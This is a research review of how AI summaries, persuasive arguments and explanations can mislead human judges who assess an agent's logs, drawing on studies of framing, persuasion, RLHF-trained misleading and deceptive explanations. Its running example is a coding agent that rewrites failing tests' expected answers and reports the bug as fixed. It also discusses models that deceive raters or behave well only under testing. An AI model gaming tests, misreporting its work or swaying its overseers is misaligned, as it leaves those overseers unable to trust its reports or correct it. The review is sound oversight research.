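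The best-known example comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who in 1981 asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72 per cent preferred the certain option. A second group chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. In the first, 400 people would die, and in the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group preferred the certain option.

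An assistant could describe the coding agent's work in either of these ways:

> After revising the function, the agent brought the last two failing tests into line with its new output. All 212 tests now pass, and the agent has reported the bug as fixed.

> The agent revised the function, but two tests still failed. It changed the answers those tests expected until all 212 passed, then reported the bug as fixed.

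Both descriptions are accurate and contain the same facts. The first sounds like routine maintenance and the second like cheating. Both omit whether the function's new output is correct, which the judge would need to know to tell maintenance from cheating.

Language models shift their wording in this way when given a goal. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 models sets of six facts about a decision, three favouring an outcome and three against it. Each model wrote one summary under neutral instructions and another on behalf of an institution that wanted the outcome, such as a company seeking more customers. The instructions didn't ask for anything misleading.

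In Giannouris and colleagues' study, the summaries written with a goal still included about 99 per cent of the facts on both sides. But favourable facts moved ahead of unfavourable ones, by about 11 percentage points on average across pairs of facts, and all 12 models shifted their wording towards the goal. Calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900" would be such a shift. A safety team that only checked whether the assistant had included every important fact would miss nearly all of this. The shifts were close to zero for most models in legal scenarios, so a more formal report style might help. The study used a language model to score the wording, and its main results concern the summaries rather than readers' decisions.

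Models also change the tone of a text without any such goal. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that 26.4 per cent of summaries differed in sentiment from the original. An earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, explains that a model labelled each original and its summary as positive, neutral or negative. Most changes were to or from neutral. For each of the four models, at most 4 per cent of summaries switched between positive and negative, on either product reviews or news interviews.

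The same team recruited 70 people to read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 84 per cent of those who read summaries said they would buy the product, compared with 52 per cent of those who read the originals. The team picked examples with extreme changes in tone, such as from negative to positive, so we can infer little about ordinary summaries from the 32-point gap. A summary that makes a negative review positive is also arguably inaccurate. Most of the models were small, and all are old by current standards.

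Subtler slants can also influence readers. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a research press release, describes an experiment in which people read summaries of historical events written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Summaries with a liberal slant made opinions more liberal among readers of all political leanings, while those with a conservative slant had a significant effect only on conservatives. Judges with a log in front of them may be harder to sway, because most questions about what an agent did have a right answer to check against, and political opinions don't.

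Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested what happens when people see both an AI summary and the material it summarizes. They asked 278 people to rate products after reading a description, and again after reading an AI summary and a set of customer reviews, in one order or the other. The researchers made positive and negative versions of each summary by reversing its claims, so the study tested content more than wording. On average, a summary moved people's attitudes by 0.64 points on a five-point scale.

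The paper's estimates imply that a negative summary moved attitudes by about 1.5 points if people read it before the reviews and 0.6 if they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and people leaned towards them when the two sources conflicted. This is encouraging for judges who read the log themselves, although four short reviews are much easier to read than a log of several hundred steps. People rated the reviews as more helpful even when the summary had moved them more.

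In the experiment closest to expert judgment, reported in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read a language model's analysis and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent over 939 responses, but in an average of 2.8 per cent of cases participants changed a right answer to a wrong one.

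Some of these switches followed an analysis that had reached the right answer. People who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one 5.6 per cent of the time when the model was also right, and 10.3 per cent of the time when it was wrong. In one case, the patient had earwax but reported hearing well. The analysis raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss, and the participant abandoned a correct answer because of that risk.

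Cheng and colleagues link the harmful switches to the models' wording, but their evidence is indirect. They didn't give a second group the same analysis in different words, and participants explained their changes only after learning the correct answer. The most common theme in those explanations was trust in the AI as an expert source, which is closer to overreliance than to framing. Their own example also shows how hard it is to change only the wording. They treat "70% of patients improve" and "30% of patients experience adverse effects" as the same data, but a patient can fail to improve without suffering an adverse effect.

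Framing may do more to help false claims than true ones. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) collected 2,400 human judgments of claims, presented either in their original form or in styles such as emotional or authoritative. Style had a statistically significant effect on how often people accepted false claims, but not true ones. The effect on false claims was only just significant (*p* = 0.038), and the lack of a significant effect on true claims doesn't show that there was none. If the pattern holds for judgments of AI behaviour, framing would mainly lead judges to accept behaviour they should reject. Knowing the topic may not protect them, since the effect appeared among people who said they knew it well, and these people were also more confident in their errors.

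More information might reduce the effect of framing. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, students could open cards with further details before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. Decisions made after opening at most one card showed a gap of 19 points between the gain and loss wordings, while decisions made after opening more showed no clear gap. But the students chose how many cards to open, so those who opened more may already have been more careful, and giving a hurried judge more of the log might not have the same effect. Framing can also affect AI judges. Two of the six models in the same study still showed gaps of 28 to 66 points after they had been able to open cards.

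## How well do AI systems argue people into wrong answers?

When an assistant selects or rewords its findings, the judge still draws the conclusion. The assistant can also argue openly for one verdict and answer the judge's doubts, as a single AI does in the set-up called consultancy.

### The quiz experiment

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested how well such arguments work, using questions with known answers. They recruited 1,242 people online, 888 as quiz takers and 354 as persuaders. Each quiz had ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and future events. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone. The rest discussed each question in a live chat, half with a human persuader and half with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader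 to argue for the right or wrong answer.

Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they were arguing for. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. The rules banned web searches.

When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 45.7 per cent of the time, compared with 35.4 per cent for the human persuaders. When it argued for the right answer, they chose it 88.6 per cent of the time, compared with 85.1 per cent. The comparison with the solo quiz allows for the mistakes that people make alone:

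| Quiz takers | Accuracy | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% | |
| Human argued for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Human argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points |

Of every 100 questions, people would have answered 70 correctly alone, but Claude's misleading arguments led them to get about 15 of those 70 wrong. This overreliance rate of roughly 22 per cent is twice the rate for human persuaders. Claude's truthful arguments led people to answer correctly about 12 of the 30 questions they would have got wrong, or 41 per cent, so people had some ability to tell good arguments from bad ones. These rates are rough because the paper reports 88.6 per cent compliance with truthful arguments but 82.4 per cent accuracy, and one would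 expect the two to be equal on a two-answer question.

People with Claude gave the right answer about 69 per cent of the time when truthful and misleading arguments were averaged together. That is almost the same as people working alone, so the average doesn't show the harm done by the misleading arguments.

A follow-up experiment used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasting questions with ones about finance and conspiracy theories. People answering alone were right 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 83.6 per cent when DeepSeek argued for the right answer and 57.8 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. On the question types that both experiments shared, DeepSeek was better than the earlier human persuaders at promoting wrong answers, but not significantly better at promoting right ones.

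Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank during the quiz. On the first question, compliance was about 13 percentage points higher with Claude than with a human. Compliance with Claude then fell by about a point per question, while compliance with humans stayed level. The fall was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80 per cent confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, they complied with Claude 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

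A judge might also grow warier of an assistant over time. Claude argued for the wrong answer in about half the cases, which gave people many chances to catch it, but an assistant that misled the judge in one case out of a hundred would give far fewer.

### AI against expert persuaders

The human persuaders in the quiz may have been weak competition, since they wrote about 14 words per question and Claude wrote 70. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems against much stronger opponents. The systems included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini released up to early 2026.

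In the first three experiments, people in an online survey rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Nobody learned whether their partner was human.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
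|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Then 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any moment in their past conversations. Coaching raised their effect by about a point, which could be due to chance. None of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

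The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to zero when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The restricted AI still shifted opinions by nearly ten points, about as much as an expert.

The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. This is only a correlation, and the experiment can't isolate the cause because the restriction changed both length and speed. Liu and colleagues had instead suggested that Claude won partly by using words of strong conviction, such as "absolutely" and "completely". Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that their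 AI systems used fewer such words than humans did, and that adjusting for them did not reduce the AI's advantage. The number of claims is therefore the better-supported explanation.

People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The total number of claims predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did.

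Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading would matter less for a safety verdict, because the verdict can enter a model's training data before the judge reconsiders it.

The policy questions had no right answers, so these experiments measure how much AI can persuade people, not how often it persuades them of something false. In the fourth experiment, the AI also influenced behaviour. After a conversation about Save the Children, people could donate part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

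### What makes an AI more persuasive?

Developers may unintentionally make an assistant more persuasive when they train it or write its instructions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. The researchers then checked 466,769 of the models' claims with an AI fact-checker, which they had compared with professional fact-checkers.

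One of their techniques resembles rewarding an assistant for winning verdicts. They trained a reward model, a second AI that scores outputs, to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the persuading model produced at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the highest-scoring one. They also fine-tuned models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, and instructed models to focus on facts and evidence.

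| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on the share of accurate claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the reply with the highest predicted persuasion (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

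The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o came from OpenAI's later training, which was not aimed at this experiment. That difference was larger than the estimated 3.2-point gain from using a hundred times as much computing power in a model's initial training. Giving models information about the listener added only about 0.4 points. Popular psychological techniques such as reframing an issue in moral terms did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive.

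Combining the most persuasive options would shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. The AI would make 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30 per cent of them would be inaccurate instead of 16 per cent.

The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Penalising an assistant for false statements would be worthwhile, but it might do little to reduce the assistant's influence, because the assistant could still overwhelm a judge with dozens of accurate observations about an agent's log.

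### When professionals push back

A judge who doubts the assistant may ask it to justify itself. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article from MIT's business school, describes what happened when 72 Boston Consulting Group employees tried this with GPT-4. The consultants had to recommend one of a fictitious company's clothing brands for investment, and researchers logged 4,339 prompts. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that the whole study included 244 consultants.

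Nobody had told GPT-4 to persuade anyone, but when consultants questioned an answer, it first added statistics and other information to support that answer. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised transparency, but kept its conclusion. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with the user.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. The consultants often asked for clarification or justification, so the model was partly doing what they asked when it gave more arguments. Walsh doesn't report a comparison with a neutral assistant or how many consultants ended up with a worse recommendation because of the exchange. GPT-4 is also several generations old. Still, the study shows why a judge who doubts a summary should check the log instead of continuing the conversation. The researchers likewise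 advise people to check facts outside the chat.

### Ability and inclination

The quiz and the political experiments show what AI systems can do when told which side to argue, but not how often an assistant would choose to mislead a judge. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a study of 10,101 people overseen by a Google DeepMind review board, separates the two. It defines propensity as the tendency to use manipulative techniques, and efficacy as the resulting change in people's beliefs or behaviour.

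The researchers gave some models a hidden goal and told them to use manipulative techniques. They gave others only the hidden goal, so any manipulation originated with the model. A comparison group of participants read information cards instead of talking to a model. Even the second condition is a limited test of whether models are inclined to manipulate, because the researchers still supplied the goal. An assistant would have to acquire a goal, such as getting behaviour accepted, from its training or instructions.

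An assistant that rarely misleads can do more good than harm on average and still be dangerous. Suppose it is as persuasive as Claude was in the quiz but argues for the wrong verdict in one case in ten. Judges would be right about 80 per cent of the time, nearly ten percentage points more than they would be alone. The assistant would stop improving their average accuracy if it argued for the wrong verdict in about 45 per cent of cases. But even at one in ten, if the cases where it misled them all involved rewritten tests, judges would do 15 points worse on those cases than they would alone.

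An assistant's inclination to mislead people is also harder to measure than its ability to do so, because a deceptive assistant might behave well whenever its situation looked like a test. A cautious developer would therefore assess how much damage the assistant could do if it tried, as well as how often it seems to try.

### Does training on human approval teach models to mislead?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train models on human approval. People rate outputs, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the main model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people approve of some wrong answers because they sound right, the main model could learn to produce more answers like that.

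*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learned to mislead the people judging their outputs. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the outputs, with bonuses for accuracy. The readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

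RLHF barely improved the models' answers, but it made wrong ones more convincing. On a reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with one based on general user preferences. On a programming task, it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. The reading model invented statistics and picked misleading quotations. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests people tended to write but failed the full set.

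Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll have since seriously challenged the claim that this was a natural result of ordinary training. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), they examined the code. It had cut the passages so short during training that about 87 per cent of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model had not seen the passages at all. The model could therefore learn only to make its answers sound right.

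Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training with a newer model, the full passages and some other corrections. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They tested only the reading task with the general reward model, and did not repeat the human study. When they cut the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the model still didn't gain reward at the expense of accuracy. The original result may therefore have depended on more than the missing text. They accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

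In another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team replied that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source, and that other developers also shorten their training texts. This reasonably describes some real judging, but the team thereby concedes that the result depends on a judge who can't check. The original study is best read as a warning about rewarding arguments without seeing the evidence, and it gives little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models.

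Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, found a similar effect in a simulated shop. A small Llama model knew whether the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted, or knew that this information was missing. The customer could see only the price. After training for immediate customer satisfaction, the model claimed that the product had the feature far more often:

| What the model knew | False or unfounded claims before training | After training |
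|---|---|---|
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| The information was missing | 20.9% | 84.5% |

The researchers estimated the model's beliefs separately, from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These estimates suggested that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the facts, rather than more confused about them. True but misleading statements also did nearly twice as much harm to customers' decisions as before. Rewarding a model for customers' satisfaction before they discover what the product is like favours pleasant falsehoods. A judge's approval has the same weakness if the judge gives it before anyone has compared the assistant's claims with the log.

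Commercial AI assistants can also mislead people by agreeing with them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites evidence that people rating AI answers tend to prefer ones that match their own beliefs, and that models trained on such ratings learn to agree with users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. An assistant with this habit would confirm whatever each judge already suspected, including a mistaken belief that the agent had behaved well, so it could push different judges towards different verdicts.

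Training on approval can therefore unintentionally produce misleading assistants, but in the clearest cases the raters could not check what they were rating. When a model that could see the passage gave the reward, honest answers earned more of it.

### Would trained judges do better?

Quiz takers could consult only their memory and a persuader, and people discussing government policy had no correct answer to find. A trained judge would have the agent's log, a written standard of acceptability and experience with the assistant's mistakes, so the quiz and opinion figures are probably too high for simple cases. For example, if the assistant says that an agent never touched its tests, one search of the log can show whether that is true, however persuasive its argument.

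The objection is weaker for long or technical records. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were experienced, had the evidence in front of them and were paid more for being right, but they accepted many more wrong outputs after the model's training. The flaws in that training undermine the claim that the model learned to mislead naturally, but its outputs still fooled people. The readers had three minutes, which is too little time to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, carefully. A judge with a log of several hundred steps and a queue of other cases could also have too little time to read carefully.

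Skill did not fully protect the programmers either. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, and wrote slightly more tests. But they relied on simple tests, which the model had learned to pass in training. Judges who always make the same few checks may be vulnerable for the same reason. Knowledge of the subject seems to help only a little. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

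How much the assistant writes also affects whether a judge can use the log. If each claim takes a minute to check, the judge needs 37 minutes to check 37 claims but only 12 to check 12. A length limit might therefore reduce the assistant's persuasive advantage and make it easier to check, though it could also give the assistant an excuse to leave out something important.

None of these experiments gave trained judges an agent's log and an assistant that defended unacceptable behaviour. A safety team could run that experiment by planting rewritten tests in ordinary logs and instructing the assistant to argue that the work was acceptable. The team could then compare the judges' false acceptances with those of other trained judges who had only the log.

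## Do explanations help judges catch the AI's errors?

In most experiments, explanations make people more willing to accept an AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. The main exception is an explanation that people can check quickly. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI decisions understandable to people, have long hoped that explanations would help people catch errors. When an assistant argues for a verdict, the judge can see its reasons and might notice that one is wrong.

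### When the AI is no better than the person

In early studies, people made more accurate decisions when the AI explained its answers, but the explanations may not have helped them catch its errors. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at eight tasks from that research and found that the AI alone did better than people using it on every one. In one task, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake or genuine were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent of the time with help, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. When an AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it improves their score, even if they learn nothing about when it is wrong.

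Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. Everyone who had help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted words for the reviews, and for the logic questions a short argument that a researcher had written or condensed from a test-preparation book.

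The AI's help was useful, but adding explanations did not significantly raise overall accuracy on any of the tasks. On beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time alone, 89 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation. Explanations tended to help when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and logic questions they lowered accuracy when it was wrong.

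When the AI was wrong about a book review, however, people who saw its explanation were five percentage points more accurate than people who saw only its answer and confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes for themselves, and so learned to rely on the AI less. Participants found out after every question whether they had been right, which would have made that learning easier.

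The logic questions show why an explanation can fail to expose an error. The researchers wrote a supporting argument for every answer option that needed one, including the wrong ones, and kept the arguments equally short and similar in tone. A skilled writer could make a brief case for any option, so a good case was weak evidence that the option was correct. Few participants seem to have tested the explanations. Only about 5 per cent mentioned using one to check the AI's reasoning when they described what they had done.

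### Explanations and source passages

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared showing people an AI's explanations with showing them the Wikipedia passages behind those explanations. They asked 80 online workers to judge claims that other people had deliberately made hard to verify. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true, with one of five kinds of help. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date. It read ten passages retrieved by a search system, then wrote a short paragraph on whether the claim was true. Its answer was right 78 per cent of the time.

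| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI's explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| The ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| The AI's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| AI arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 74 per cent of the time with explanations and 73 per cent with passages, but explanations took them about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. When the explanation was wrong, people were right 35 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for unaided people. Wrong explanations therefore led people to misjudge at least 29 per cent of the claims they would have got right alone.

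Average accuracy can hide this problem when the assistant is usually right. Judges were eight points more accurate with explanations than with passages when the AI was right, but 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. On these figures, passages give better average accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 30 per cent of the time.

Showing the passages alongside the explanation did not clearly solve this. People given both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they were probably reading the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they were right only 43 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for people given only the passages. Each condition had just 16 people, so the 11-point difference is uncertain.

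When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41 per cent of cases) was that it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 rejected the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave places of death and burial that confirmed it. More capable models presumably contradict themselves less often, which would leave judges with fewer clues. Other errors were harder to see, and some people said they had trusted an explanation because it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

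Asking the AI to argue both sides raised people's accuracy from 35 to 56 per cent where the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87 to 73 per cent where the single explanation was right. People mostly went by which argument sounded stronger, and this could fail when the model invented a fact. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. The argument against it correctly put him fifth and the argument for it repeated that he was third, so people could not tell from the two arguments which was true.

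Bansal and colleagues tried something similar, explaining the AI's second choice only when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Judges who become suspicious of an answer still have to find the right one.

### Honest and deceptive reasons

The wrong explanations in Si and colleagues' study were mostly the model's own mistakes. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) instead tested explanations designed to argue for the wrong answer. The full experiment, reported in the team's *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), had 1,192 participants and about 23,800 ratings. Roughly half the participants rated news headlines and the rest trivia.

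Each person rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw feedback from an AI and could then change the rating. About half of the feedback was deceptive. Some people saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", and others saw a label followed by an explanation. To produce the explanations, the researchers gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than GPT-3.5, a statement and the words "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", and let it finish the sentence. They then filtered and fact-checked the results, and kept one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines.

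The regression estimates in the 2025 paper imply these average ratings after feedback:

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Honest explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Deceptive label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

People could barely tell true headlines from false ones when shown deceptive labels, and they found the false headlines slightly more believable when shown deceptive explanations. Most of the harm came from the label. The explanation lowered ratings of true headlines and raised ratings of false ones by a further quarter of a point each. The paper reports larger drops for true headlines, 1.72 and 0.72, but these are the differences between the effects on true and false headlines.

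Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. This is limited evidence that deception is more persuasive, because the team had not planned the comparison in advance. The figures also suggest that people already leaned towards the right answer before they saw any feedback, which would have left them less room to move towards the truth than away from it.

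The trivia results limit the finding further. Explanations did not significantly increase the effect of deceptive labels on trivia, because the labels alone were already so influential. By the paper's estimates, people who saw deceptive labels rated false trivia at about 3.5 and true trivia at 2.4. Danry and colleagues suggest that people are less personally invested in trivia, so they may not need reasons to change their minds.

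One true headline reported that President Biden had visited US troops in Poland. To support the label "FALSE", GPT-3 wrote that Biden had never visited troops in Poland, but had visited troops in Germany who might later go there. The detail about Germany makes the denial more believable because it suggests how someone could have got the story wrong, although a visit to Germany would not rule out a visit to Poland.

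Danry and colleagues classed this explanation as logically valid, since the headline would have to be false if everything in the explanation were true. For the honest label, GPT-3 wrote only that Biden was in Poland in March. The team classed that as invalid, because he could have been in Poland without visiting any troops. A reader who compared the two explanations by their logic alone would have chosen the wrong label.

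Flawed logic made some deceptive explanations less persuasive. A false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, a US provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3 supported it by describing a bus tour with a different name. Even if the tour were real, it would not show that the "Abort-a-Palooza" was, and a reader can see this without looking anything up. Logically invalid deceptive explanations were less persuasive than valid ones by an estimated 0.35 points for false headlines (*p* = 0.02), but validity made no significant difference for true headlines.

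Danry and colleagues conclude that people should learn to recognise invalid arguments. That would help with the bus tour, but not with the visit to Poland, where the error was factual. The benefit may also be small, because the paper's estimates imply that even invalid deceptive explanations made false headlines about 0.6 points more believable than honest explanations did. The valid and invalid explanations also belonged to different headlines, so other differences between the headlines could explain part of the result.

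No personal trait that Danry and colleagues measured reliably protected people from deceptive AI feedback. Participants took a three-question cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people resist a tempting first answer, but their scores made no significant difference to how much deceptive feedback swayed them. People who trusted AI more were more easily misled by labels, and adding explanations did not significantly change this. People who said they knew more about a headline's subject were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. The researchers suggest overconfidence as one possible reason.

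GPT-3 is many generations old, so the size of these effects may not hold for current models. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. They found no consistent advantage for the truthful side across several leading models. People who heard the case for a conspiracy also reported more trust in AI than people who heard the case against it, though later corrections reversed the effect on their beliefs. The study used whole conversations, while Danry and colleagues tested one-paragraph reasons, so it does not repeat their test. But it gives no sign that newer models have lost the ability to make falsehoods convincing.

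### When checking is cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues found conditions in which explanations do help. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many people will accept the answer without checking. An explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than solving the problem from scratch.

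In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80 per cent accuracy. Some people also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall.

In the first study, highlighted routes made no clear difference in small or medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, they reduced how often people accepted wrong answers. Solving a maze of that size is slow, but checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall is fairly quick.

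The next two studies varied how hard the explanation was to check. When the AI gave its route in words, such as "left, up, right," people accepted wrong answers about as often as they did with no explanation. The written route contained the same information as the highlighted one, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version.

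In a fourth study, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze paid 50 cents instead of one cent. A safety team could likewise give judges enough time per case and reward them for accuracy instead of speed.

The measure in these studies also counts wrong answers that people might have chosen without the AI. This does not undermine the comparison between explanations, because the researchers used the same measure for every version. The use of mazes is a more serious limitation, because there are few real problems in which errors are so easy to see.

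### Verifiable and plausible explanations

The maze results are consistent with the others because the tasks differ in how easily an explanation reveals a wrong answer. In a maze, no unbroken route leads to a wrong exit, so anyone who follows the AI's route carefully will find the flaw. But a wrong answer to a logic question can still have a persuasive argument behind it, and a false label on a headline can follow logically from an invented fact.

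For an explanation to be verifiable, the judge must therefore be able to check it against something the assistant did not write, with much less effort than judging the case from scratch. The check must also be likely to fail if the verdict is wrong. An explanation that lacks either property may make the verdict sound right, but it does little to protect the judge from the assistant's errors.

Checking a written maze route would have shown whether the AI's answer was right, but it took too much work. The highlighted words in Bansal and colleagues' reviews were easy to check, since anyone could see that they were in the review, but they didn't show whether the AI was right, because a negative review can contain plenty of positive words. GPT-3.5's paragraphs often had neither advantage, since checking one properly meant reading the passages, which was most of the work of judging the claim.

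An assistant that judges the coding agent's work could offer rationales of both kinds:

| The assistant's rationale | What the judge can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changed the expected answers in two tests at step 340. | The log at step 340 | Whether the change was justified |
| The project's rules allow agents to edit tests. | The written rules | Whether they cover this edit |
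| The agent did not change any test files. | The files before and after the agent's work | Whether it cheated in some other way |
| The agent meant to correct outdated tests. | Perhaps the agent's own account | Whether that account is true |

A citation can be accurate without supporting the verdict. Suppose the rules allow agents to edit tests, but only after a person has approved the change. A judge who looks up the rule and sees the word "allow" may feel that they have checked the rationale, even though the condition that matters is in the next sentence. The detail about troops in Germany similarly made a false label more believable without supporting it.

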